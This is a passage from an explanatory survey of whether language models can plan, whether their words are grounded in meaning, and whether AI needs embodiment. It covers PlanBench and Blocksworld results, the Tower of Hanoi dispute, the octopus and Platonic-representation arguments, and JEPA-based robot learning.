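Written reasoning uses this exception. In the cup problem, a model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each new token requires only one small update. A network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but can solve new kinds of serial problem if the number grows in proportion to the input. In experiments for *Chain of Thought Empowers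 Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers needed written steps on all three serial problems tested.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that asking for a chain of thought changes the original problem. That objection was reasonable when a person had to tell the model which steps to write, but reasoning models produce their own steps and usually write more of them for harder problems. The theorems prove that a transformer with suitable parameters exists, but not that training will find those parameters. Written steps also bring back the risk of compounding errors, since each extra step can go wrong. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether models plan well in practice.

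### Blocksworld with the names changed

The best-known experiments use *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Its main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 steps to solve. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and relations in these problems with unrelated words. Conventional planning programs ignore the meanings of names, so the change doesn't affect them, but a model that recalls plans from its training data should do much worse.

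*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for ten ordinary language models and for OpenAI's first reasoning models. The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the standard problems, but none of the ten reached 5% on the renamed ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. This is strong evidence that these models relied on familiar wording.

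The reasoning model o1-preview did much better, solving 97.8% of the standard problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones and 37.3% of those with completely random strings as names. With the usual names, it solved only 23.6% of larger problems that required 20 to 40 steps. Given 100 problems with no solution, it correctly identified 27 and produced a full but useless plan for 54. Valmeekam and colleagues compared it with Fast Downward, a conventional planner, which solved all 600 problems in each version and took about a quarter of a second per problem. On the standard version, o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem.

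### Adding an external checker

Kambhampati's group still sees a role for language models in planning. In its LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it. For Blocksworld, the checker applies the moves one by one and reports errors, such as an attempt to lift a block with another on top. The model then proposes a new plan, and this repeats until a plan passes or the process reaches a set limit. Any plan that passes is valid if the checker's description of the world is right, but there is no guarantee that the model will propose a valid plan.

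Kambhampati and colleagues report that up to 15 rounds of this raised performance to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery problem. In Mystery Blocksworld, performance reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a solution. The checker also had to be a separate program. When GPT-4 judged its own answers to a problem similar to map colouring, it did worse than if it had kept its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct ones.

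This scheme answers the compounding-error argument because it gives the system a reliable way to detect mistakes. But somebody has to write the checker, which is easy for blocks and harder for a business trip with vague preferences. A model can help write one, but then the guarantee holds only if the model described the problem correctly. After o1 appeared, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) recommended using reasoning models in the same loop, where their proposals would be better but still fallible.

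### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that even reasoning models have a basic limit. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

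Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles and did better on medium-sized ones, but on large puzzles the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models started to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

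The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was written largely by Claude Opus. It argued that the largest towers needed longer answers than the models could give. At ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models usually got 15 disks right. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study had counted these cases as failures.

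The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors, and Marcus dismissed it on those grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the point about impossible puzzles is correct. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (Chan, 2025) makes the same point and describes an attempt to reproduce the Hanoi results. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then output a wrong list of moves without reasoning about it. This would explain why models wrote less on harder puzzles.

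Apple's revised paper drops the towers above 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The remaining results are harder to explain away. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before any output limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still had difficulty at around eight disks.

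Even so, a sudden collapse is not evidence of a special limit on reasoning, because small error rates compound over many moves. A model that got 99% of moves right and never corrected itself would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks 0.003% of the time. The drop is steep because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A steady error rate does not explain why Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, but Chan's observation that it gave up on tall towers might explain this.

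Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to execute it fully. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying it also did not help on a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap sides, so prior knowledge of the Hanoi algorithm is probably not the whole reason. Either way, the result shows that models could not reliably follow a procedure for hundreds of steps, which is a real weakness but not the same as being unable to plan.

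River Crossing is a better test of planning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably get 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes almost 200 crossings. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this works for any number of pairs. A three-seat boat allows few safe sequences, so the solver has to look ahead, and the model had difficulty with that search rather than with the number of steps.

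The two sides also disagree about whether models should be tested with tools. Chan questions judging a language model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots already have, and admits to being unable to write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues compare using a code interpreter to using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to assess the student's understanding. Chan is judging the whole system, while Shojaee and colleagues are judging the model alone. A puzzle with a famous algorithm is a poor test of planning in either case.

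### Harder planning tests

Later models have overturned the simplest version of the critics' claim. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They compared language models, which could not use tools, with conventional planners, which had 30 minutes per problem. A separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems each system solved, first with meaningful names in the problems and then with random strings in their place.

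| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, solved slightly more problems overall than Scorpion Maidu, the winner of the competition's main track, but the gap between them varied widely by type of problem. In Spanner, where it helps to repeat the same actions, Gemini solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which is about managing exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

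The results with random names are the best evidence against the idea that models only recall plans. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised the disguised problem in four of the eight domains, identifying Sokoban, for example, from a grid with boxes to push. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, where its score should have fallen more if recognition explained its success.

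*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examined how Gemini 3 Pro solves very large Blocksworld problems. In successful attempts, the model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest possible plan, however long the plan was. The theory of written reasoning predicts this if the model works through the problem step by step. The model could also solve large problems rewritten as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, though it began to make mistakes sooner.

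The study's comparison with conventional planners is less informative because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem. The study's problems were also easy to split into separate parts, since each tower contained at most one block that the goal required. When the researchers put two such blocks in each tower, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but its valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It found the shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, down from 21%. The model is still weak at handling goals that interfere with each other, as in the three-block example, at least when the plan has to be efficient.

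The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves fairly described the models of 2023 and early 2024, but it is wrong about those of 2026. Kambhampati's case for an external checker has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker would have had no reliable way to tell invalid plans from valid ones. Conventional planners also need much less computation where they apply, often taking seconds on one processor, and Corrêa and colleagues note that these planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

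All these tests give the model a complete and correct description of what each action does. Elsewhere, an agent often has to discover this for itself before it can plan, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

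## Grounding: whether words learned from text have meaning

Replacing the names in Blocksworld with random ones does not affect conventional planners, because nothing in those programs connects the word "block" to actual blocks. The people who read the plans supply that connection. Many critics think that the words language models produce likewise have meaning only for their users.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his question of how the meaning of symbols can belong to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad's example is someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up the word for "horse", finds a string of unknown characters, looks those up and finds more. *How Is Meaning Grounded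 in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, infers that at least some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions. Once a learner has enough of these words, definitions can supply the rest, so it matters how many words must be learned without them.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different connections. The word "coconut" could have any of these:

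| Kind of grounding | What it connects "coconut" to |
|---|---|
| Reference | Actual coconuts |
| Perception | How coconuts look, feel and smell |
| Action | How to crack or throw one |
| Conversation | What the other speaker means by the word, checked by asking if necessary |
| Concepts | "Palm", "shell", "milk" and other related ideas |

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use a similar list, which treats perception and action as one item and adds links to a store of facts. They argue that only reference answers Harnad's question. Harnad proposed tying symbols to sensory representations, but a mental image of a coconut is another representation inside the system, and something still has to make it an image of coconuts.

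### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning (NLU stands for natural language understanding). It has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey or achieve. These intents concern something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form, such as marks on a page.
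3. A learner cannot work out a relation from data that show only one side of it.

In their notation, meaning is a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke. Understanding is recovering i from e. A text corpus contains only the expressions, so a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning.

To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. The octopus manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no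 useful answer. GPT-2, a 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that the octopus will eventually be found out. The prediction has held up poorly, since Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They also retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Modern models are trained on far more text about coconuts and bears than the octopus overheard, but Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text was irrelevant. Bender and Koller defend their argument by saying that it covers only systems trained purely to predict text, whereas developers also train commercial chatbots on human judgements.

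### Meaning without intent or reference

The first premise is partly a choice of definition. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends it by arguing that most expressions have several possible interpretations, and only the speaker's intention determines which one is meant. Bender and Koller give the example of a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon", meaning to pose with a hand inside the coat. On this view, a model without intentions produces sentences that mean nothing until a reader interprets them.

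But Bender and Koller also recognise a standing meaning, which an expression keeps across all its uses. A listener needs to know the standing meaning of "Napoleon" before guessing what the photographer wants. A system could in principle learn standing meanings without any intentions, so its lack of intentions does not prove that it has learned no meaning. Bender and Koller reply that standing meanings also connect language to things outside it, and that text leaves out this connection as well.

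Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected this requirement in 2022. They argued that much of meaning comes from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. Someone who understands "bachelor" can infer "unmarried" and "male" from it. Text contains plenty of evidence about such relations, and whether a model has captured them depends on how its internal states relate to each other, not on the kind of data it learned from. This account works well for words like "justice" or "unicorn", where there is nothing to point at.

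It works less well for words whose relations leave their reference open. If someone exchanged "left" and "right" in every text ever written, a model trained on the altered texts would learn the same network of relations with the two labels swapped, and nothing in either set of texts would show which one matched the world. This gives Bender and Koller only limited support, because a single observation of which hand most people write with would be enough to determine what both words mean wherever they are used.

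### What text reveals about colour and space

Text contains only form, in that it consists of characters, but those characters depend partly on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "Veni, vidi, vici", which lists events in the order they happened. More generally, people write about red and orange, or about neighbouring cities, in ways that partly reflect how those things are related. A learner that sees only text might therefore infer some of what the text refers to in the world, as the Othello network in the section on world models inferred a board from lists of moves.

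Several studies that Coelho Mollo and Millière review tested this on colour and space. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) built small grids of text characters in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". After GPT-3 saw examples of some directions, it could name others, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual associations no longer held. They also gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes for red, green and blue light, and it produced good codes for other names. The colour result is weaker evidence, because web pages often list such codes. Abdou and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by examining how language models represent colour words internally. They found that the arrangement of these representations partly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people.

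These results count against the absolute form of the third premise. The models had learned much of the structure of colour and space from text, and a few examples were enough to connect that structure to grids and colour codes, which lie outside ordinary prose. Harnad's dictionary learner could do the same if a few words were grounded in advance. But colour and direction are unusually orderly, and the grids and codes were themselves text. Matching their structure does not show that "red" referred to red things for GPT-3 before it was given the examples.

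### Causal history and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain what makes a word refer to something. They call Harnad's question, as applied to language models, the vector grounding problem, because these models turn words into vectors (lists of numbers). They draw on philosophical theories that say an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning preserved it because it carried that information. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because they respond to edges and because detecting edges helped animals survive. When such a neuron fires with no edge present, it has failed at its function, so these theories also explain how a representation can be wrong.

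Language models meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because a chain of testimony links them to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as another link in that chain.

The second condition is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards a model for predicting words, whether or not the text is true. The main argument therefore relies on later training, in which people rate answers partly for factual accuracy. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive this training because they carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that pretraining alone can have this effect in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move.

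One weakness is that raters reward answers they believe, even when those answers are false. Training might therefore preserve states that track people's opinions rather than the facts. This is less of a problem for reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where the score does not depend on what anyone believes.

Critics also object that the conditions are too easy to meet. When Coelho Mollo and Millière revisited the paper in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, a philosophy website, one reader replied that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Another pointed out that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they claim only that some of a model's states are about the world, not that the model understands anything. In the same way,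 a neuron can represent an edge without understanding edges. This makes their conclusion easier to defend but less useful to someone who wants to show that language models understand what they write. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved.

### Do text and image models converge?

If text carries enough information about the world, a model trained on text and one trained on images might come to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this is happening in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, with text and images as different shadows of one world. Huh and colleagues suggest that as models grow and learn more tasks, fewer ways of representing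 the world work for every task.

They tested this on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 others that an image model represented most similarly, then did the same for the captions with a language model. The alignment score is the average share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common:

s = (number of shared neighbours) / k, with k = 10

Better language models had higher scores. But *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 0.135 for one typical pair of models on the original 1,024 items. On average, the two models' lists of 10 neighbours had 1.35 neighbours in common, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

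Koepke and colleagues argue that even this agreement was coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. With millions of items, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the score for agreement between image and language models fell to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the larger number of items does not explain the fall. The score between image and language models stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Recent language models also matched image models less well than the earlier trend predicted from their reasoning test results.

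Details missing from captions do not seem to explain the whole difference. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains had mostly stopped by 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two image models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that measures of overall similarity can make larger networks look more alike by chance, because larger networks have more dimensions and offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement about which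 items are related also extends to the global scale, but agreement about exact distances is much weaker.

Similarity between two language models is even weaker evidence, because it may come from their shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks were more similar to each other than trained ones were.

A different kind of experiment gives the hypothesis more support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took the vector that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a given word, rotated it to fit a model that handles both images and text, and added it to the second model's representation of one region of a picture. The second model then reported a different object in that region. A single rotation fitted on some words also worked for others. But the second model had also learned from text, so some of the match may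 come from language rather than from a shared representation of what things look like.

Text and image models therefore share broad categories and many relations, but not one detailed representation of the world. Even complete convergence would not answer Harnad's question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models does not show what their representations are about, because the models may have learned the same accidental correlations.

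### Images, sound and tools

Bender and Koller described a test in which a model learns from English text and unlabelled photographs, with no link between them, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They thought the training data made this impossible, but part of the task has since proved possible. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 study that used one simple learned map to connect a language model to a separately trained image model, and the combined model answered questions about pictures well. Learning the map required some images paired with text. Koepke and colleagues mention a 2025 method that matches images to words without any pairs, but it has worked only on small sets, such as 100 object categories.

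Commercial models now train on images paired with text, and sometimes on sound, so the second premise is false for them. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach a model meaning, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. They also describe a model trained on Java programs without ever seeing what the programs do when they run. A model that learns by using tools to run code and observe the results has the information that this one lacked.

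Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding other kinds of data does not by itself ground a model's words, because pixels can be as detached from the world as text. They consider CLIP a poor candidate for reference because its training rewards matching images with captions, not accuracy about the world. By the same reasoning, attaching a camera or a robot arm to a trained language model does not ground its words unless the model then learns from its successes and failures. When a model works inside a scaffold, it is also unclear whether the meaning belongs to the model or to the whole system.

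### Whether behaviour could settle it

Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". This claim can be tested only if someone specifies the task in advance. Otherwise, a critic can dismiss every success by saying the test was not sensitive enough.

If Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is right, behavioural tests and probes cannot by themselves establish whether a model's words refer to anything. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to be identical to those of a trained model. It would give the same answers as the trained model and have the same internal activity, but on their theory its words would refer to nothing because it has no history of learning. Someone who thinks conceptual role is enough for meaning would say that both networks' words have meaning.

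This weakens grounding as an argument about the limits of scaling. If two systems can behave identically when only one is grounded, a system does not need grounding in that sense to perform well. A critic who expects ungrounded models to reach a limit must therefore mean that they lack something that affects behaviour, such as information. The most plausible examples are things people rarely write down because they learn them by doing, such as how tightly to hold a wet glass.

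## Embodiment and learning from the physical world

Many researchers think AI needs the kind of experience that people get from seeing and handling things, but they disagree about why, and their arguments involve three separate claims:

- The body claim is that general intelligence requires a body that the system controls.
- The senses claim is that it requires learning from sensory data, such as video, but not a body.
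- The skill claim is that handling objects is one more ability, which text does not teach and which an otherwise intelligent system could lack.

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but "It doesn't need to be physical reality. It could be simulated." He added that many of his colleagues in computer vision think AI needs a body.

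### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play good chess but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find difficult can be much easier to automate than tasks they do without thinking. Moravec argued that this is because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. The brain handles seeing so well that people don't notice how difficult it is.

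LeCun's modern version of the paradox is that language models can pass the bar exam, but no AI can learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt, as a ten-year-old can. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed far more than 20 hours of driving. The driving example is therefore now about how efficiently machines learn, and even that comparison leaves out the teenager's 17 years of practice at seeing and moving. The paradox shows that physical skill lags behind other abilities, but not that this lag holds them back.

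### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun's main argument for the claim about the senses compares the amount of data received by a language model and a young child. Le (2025) sets out the calculation in *Model Distillation*. A large language model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres to the brain, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second. Two eyes therefore deliver 20 million bytes per second, or about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes in four years. On these figures, the child has received over 50 times as much data as the model.

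The result depends heavily on the inputs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that by July 2026 LeCun was putting the text at about 10^14 bytes. Other estimates of how much data the optic nerves carry are much lower than his, between 1 and 10 megabits per second.

| Assumptions | Child's visual data (bytes) | Training text (bytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 figures | 1.15 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | 58 |
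| Same child, 2026 text figure | 1.15 × 10^15 | 10^14 | 12 |
| 10 megabits per second, 2026 text figure | 7 × 10^13 | 10^14 | 0.7 |

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A camera pointed at an empty wall produces a huge file that mostly repeats itself. Fridman objected in the interview that language is already highly compressed, because people pick out what matters before they write. LeCun replied that language describes the world only approximately, and that people mostly plan physical tasks by imagining the results rather than by using words. He also defends redundancy because, in Le's summary, a system that learns by predicting hidden parts of its data needs it; the system can't predict one part of a signal from another if the parts are unrelated. This is a good reason to train on video, but it undermines the comparison, because redundant bytes can help a system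 learn without each adding new knowledge.

A more serious problem for the argument is that people who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data that LeCun counts, yet reach full human intelligence. A child therefore does not need 10^15 bytes of visual data to become intelligent. Blind children still learn from touch, sound and their own movements, so they do not refute the senses claim in general. Children with muscle diseases that prevent them from ever walking usually develop normal intelligence, which counts against any version of the body claim that requires extensive physical activity.

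Children may also owe some of their abilities to evolution. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to store a detailed description of the world, but it can specify how the brain is wired, what infants pay attention to and how they learn. Foals, for example, can walk within hours of birth, before they have had much sensory experience. If evolution supplies much of what a child starts with, the child's own data are only part of the total, so their volume does not show how much data a machine would need.

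If the comparison counts only words, the child receives far less data than the model. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million by the age of four, and calls this estimate ludicrously high. LeCun's model trained on roughly 100,000 times as many tokens. Something other than words must make up the difference. The senses, evolution and a better learning method could all contribute, but the calculation can't show how much each one does.

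### How a JEPA learns and plans

In 2022 LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), to address a problem with predicting video. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same usefully for every possible image. In LeCun's example, a camera pans around a room. A system might predict that a wall will come into view, but not the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details.

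A JEPA predicts a summary of the image instead. It receives two related views, such as a complete picture and one with parts missing, or one video frame and the next. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small version that learns from recordings of actions and their results. An encoder turns the current frame into a list of 192 numbers, called an embedding. A predictor takes this embedding and an action, such as a push to the left, and outputs the embedding it expects for the next frame. The encoder then processes the real next frame, and training reduces

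L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ·R

Here ẑ is the predicted embedding and z is the real one, so the first term is the squared distance between them. The encoder can leave out the carpet's texture if this makes the next embedding easier to predict.

Without the second term, the encoder could give the same 192 numbers for every image. The predictor could then repeat them and never make an error, but the embeddings would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. The penalty R prevents it, and λ sets the penalty's weight. To compute R, Maes and colleagues project many embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measure how far the distribution of values in each direction is from a bell curve. Identical embeddings would all land on one point in each direction, so the penalty would be large.

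To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a similar embedding. Suppose the embedding were just a cup's position in centimetres, with the cup at 10 and the goal at 16. Pushing the cup 4 and then 1 would leave it at 15, a squared distance of 1 from the goal, while pushing it 3 twice would reduce the distance to 0. A real system samples many random action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones close to them and repeats. It then carries out only the first action or first few, takes a new observation and plans again, so prediction errors have less time to build up.

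LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics card. In simulation, it learned to push a block into position and to move a cube with a robot arm. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported, but not significantly when one changed colour, so it was more sensitive to physically impossible movement than to an odd appearance. It did worse than two rival systems at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that it can plan only a short way ahead.

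### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

The best-known test outside simulation is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder of up to one billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The encoder learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze it and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, along with records of how the arm moved. The robot data had no task labels and did not mark which attempts had succeeded.

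They tested the result on the same type of arm in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, which had learned to imitate actions from more than a million robot recordings, plus the dataset that supplied the 62 hours. The table gives the average success rate over ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
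| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also used Cosmos, a video generator, to plan in the same way. It never succeeded in picking up and placing an object, and took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

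These results support LeCun's view that a system can learn much about the physical world by watching and needs only a little experience of acting. They also favour predicting embeddings over generating video, at least for planning on limited hardware. But the researchers helped V-JEPA 2 considerably in the test by giving it a photograph of the goal and, for picking up and placing an object, photographs of two intermediate stages. They also tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well. The model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they extended, which resembles the weakness that LeCun attributes to language models.

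The training data also weaken LeCun's comparison with children. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts. Its clips were short and low-resolution, so the difference in bytes is smaller, but hours of watching alone do not account for a four-year-old's ability. Increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy at recognising actions and objects by only one percentage point.

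### Successors and AMI Labs

V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 update, improved the success rate for grasping by 20%. A larger improvement came from changing how the system plans. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) kept V-JEPA 2's encoder but trained a new predictor that also accepts written instructions, then fine-tuned it on 200 recordings from the arm used in the test. Over five tasks, including opening a drawer and pressing a button, the arm succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts when given a picture of the goal and 94 of 100 when given a typed instruction. Planning took 1.2 seconds. The arm also completed 11 of 15 chains of four instructions, about as many as expected if each instruction had a 94% chance of success. Because of the fine-tuning, these figures do not measure how well the system would do on an unfamiliar robot.

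Researchers have also started to scale up JEPAs, as they did language models. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on about 2.87 million recordings from 12 types of robot, and studied their scaling laws. LeCun objects to scaling text prediction rather than to scaling itself. If JEPAs eventually succeed, scaled deep learning will have succeeded too, though with different data and a different prediction target.

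LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports raised $1.03 billion. The public evidence for its approach comes mainly from research papers by LeCun and his collaborators, rather than from a working robot or product. The LeWorldModel team, for example, lists universities and Samsung as its employers, not AMI. According to Tech Times, a group of papers from May 2026 supports the choice of what a JEPA tries to predict but shows that current models remain brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026) says that LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October that a small model with suitable data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Turning a better representation into better behaviour will still take further work. At Brown University in April 2026, LeCun said that within five years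 researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### Generated worlds and robot policies

Other researchers are pursuing the approach that LeCun rejects. Google DeepMind's Genie generates interactive worlds. A user or an AI agent chooses an action, and the model generates the next images to match. Such worlds could give an agent almost unlimited practice without a body, and this would satisfy LeCun's condition, which allows the reality to be simulated. But the agent would also be trained on the generator's mistakes. If cups sometimes passed through tables in the generated world, the agent might learn to expect this. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies a JEPA to driving, notes that even very realistic video generators may not reliably capture physical laws.

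A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink", directly into movements for the robot. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it on recordings of robots. This lets the robot use what the model learned from text, for example that dirty plates belong in a sink. The model need not explicitly predict the results of its movements, although Zhu points out that acting well often requires it to capture them implicitly.

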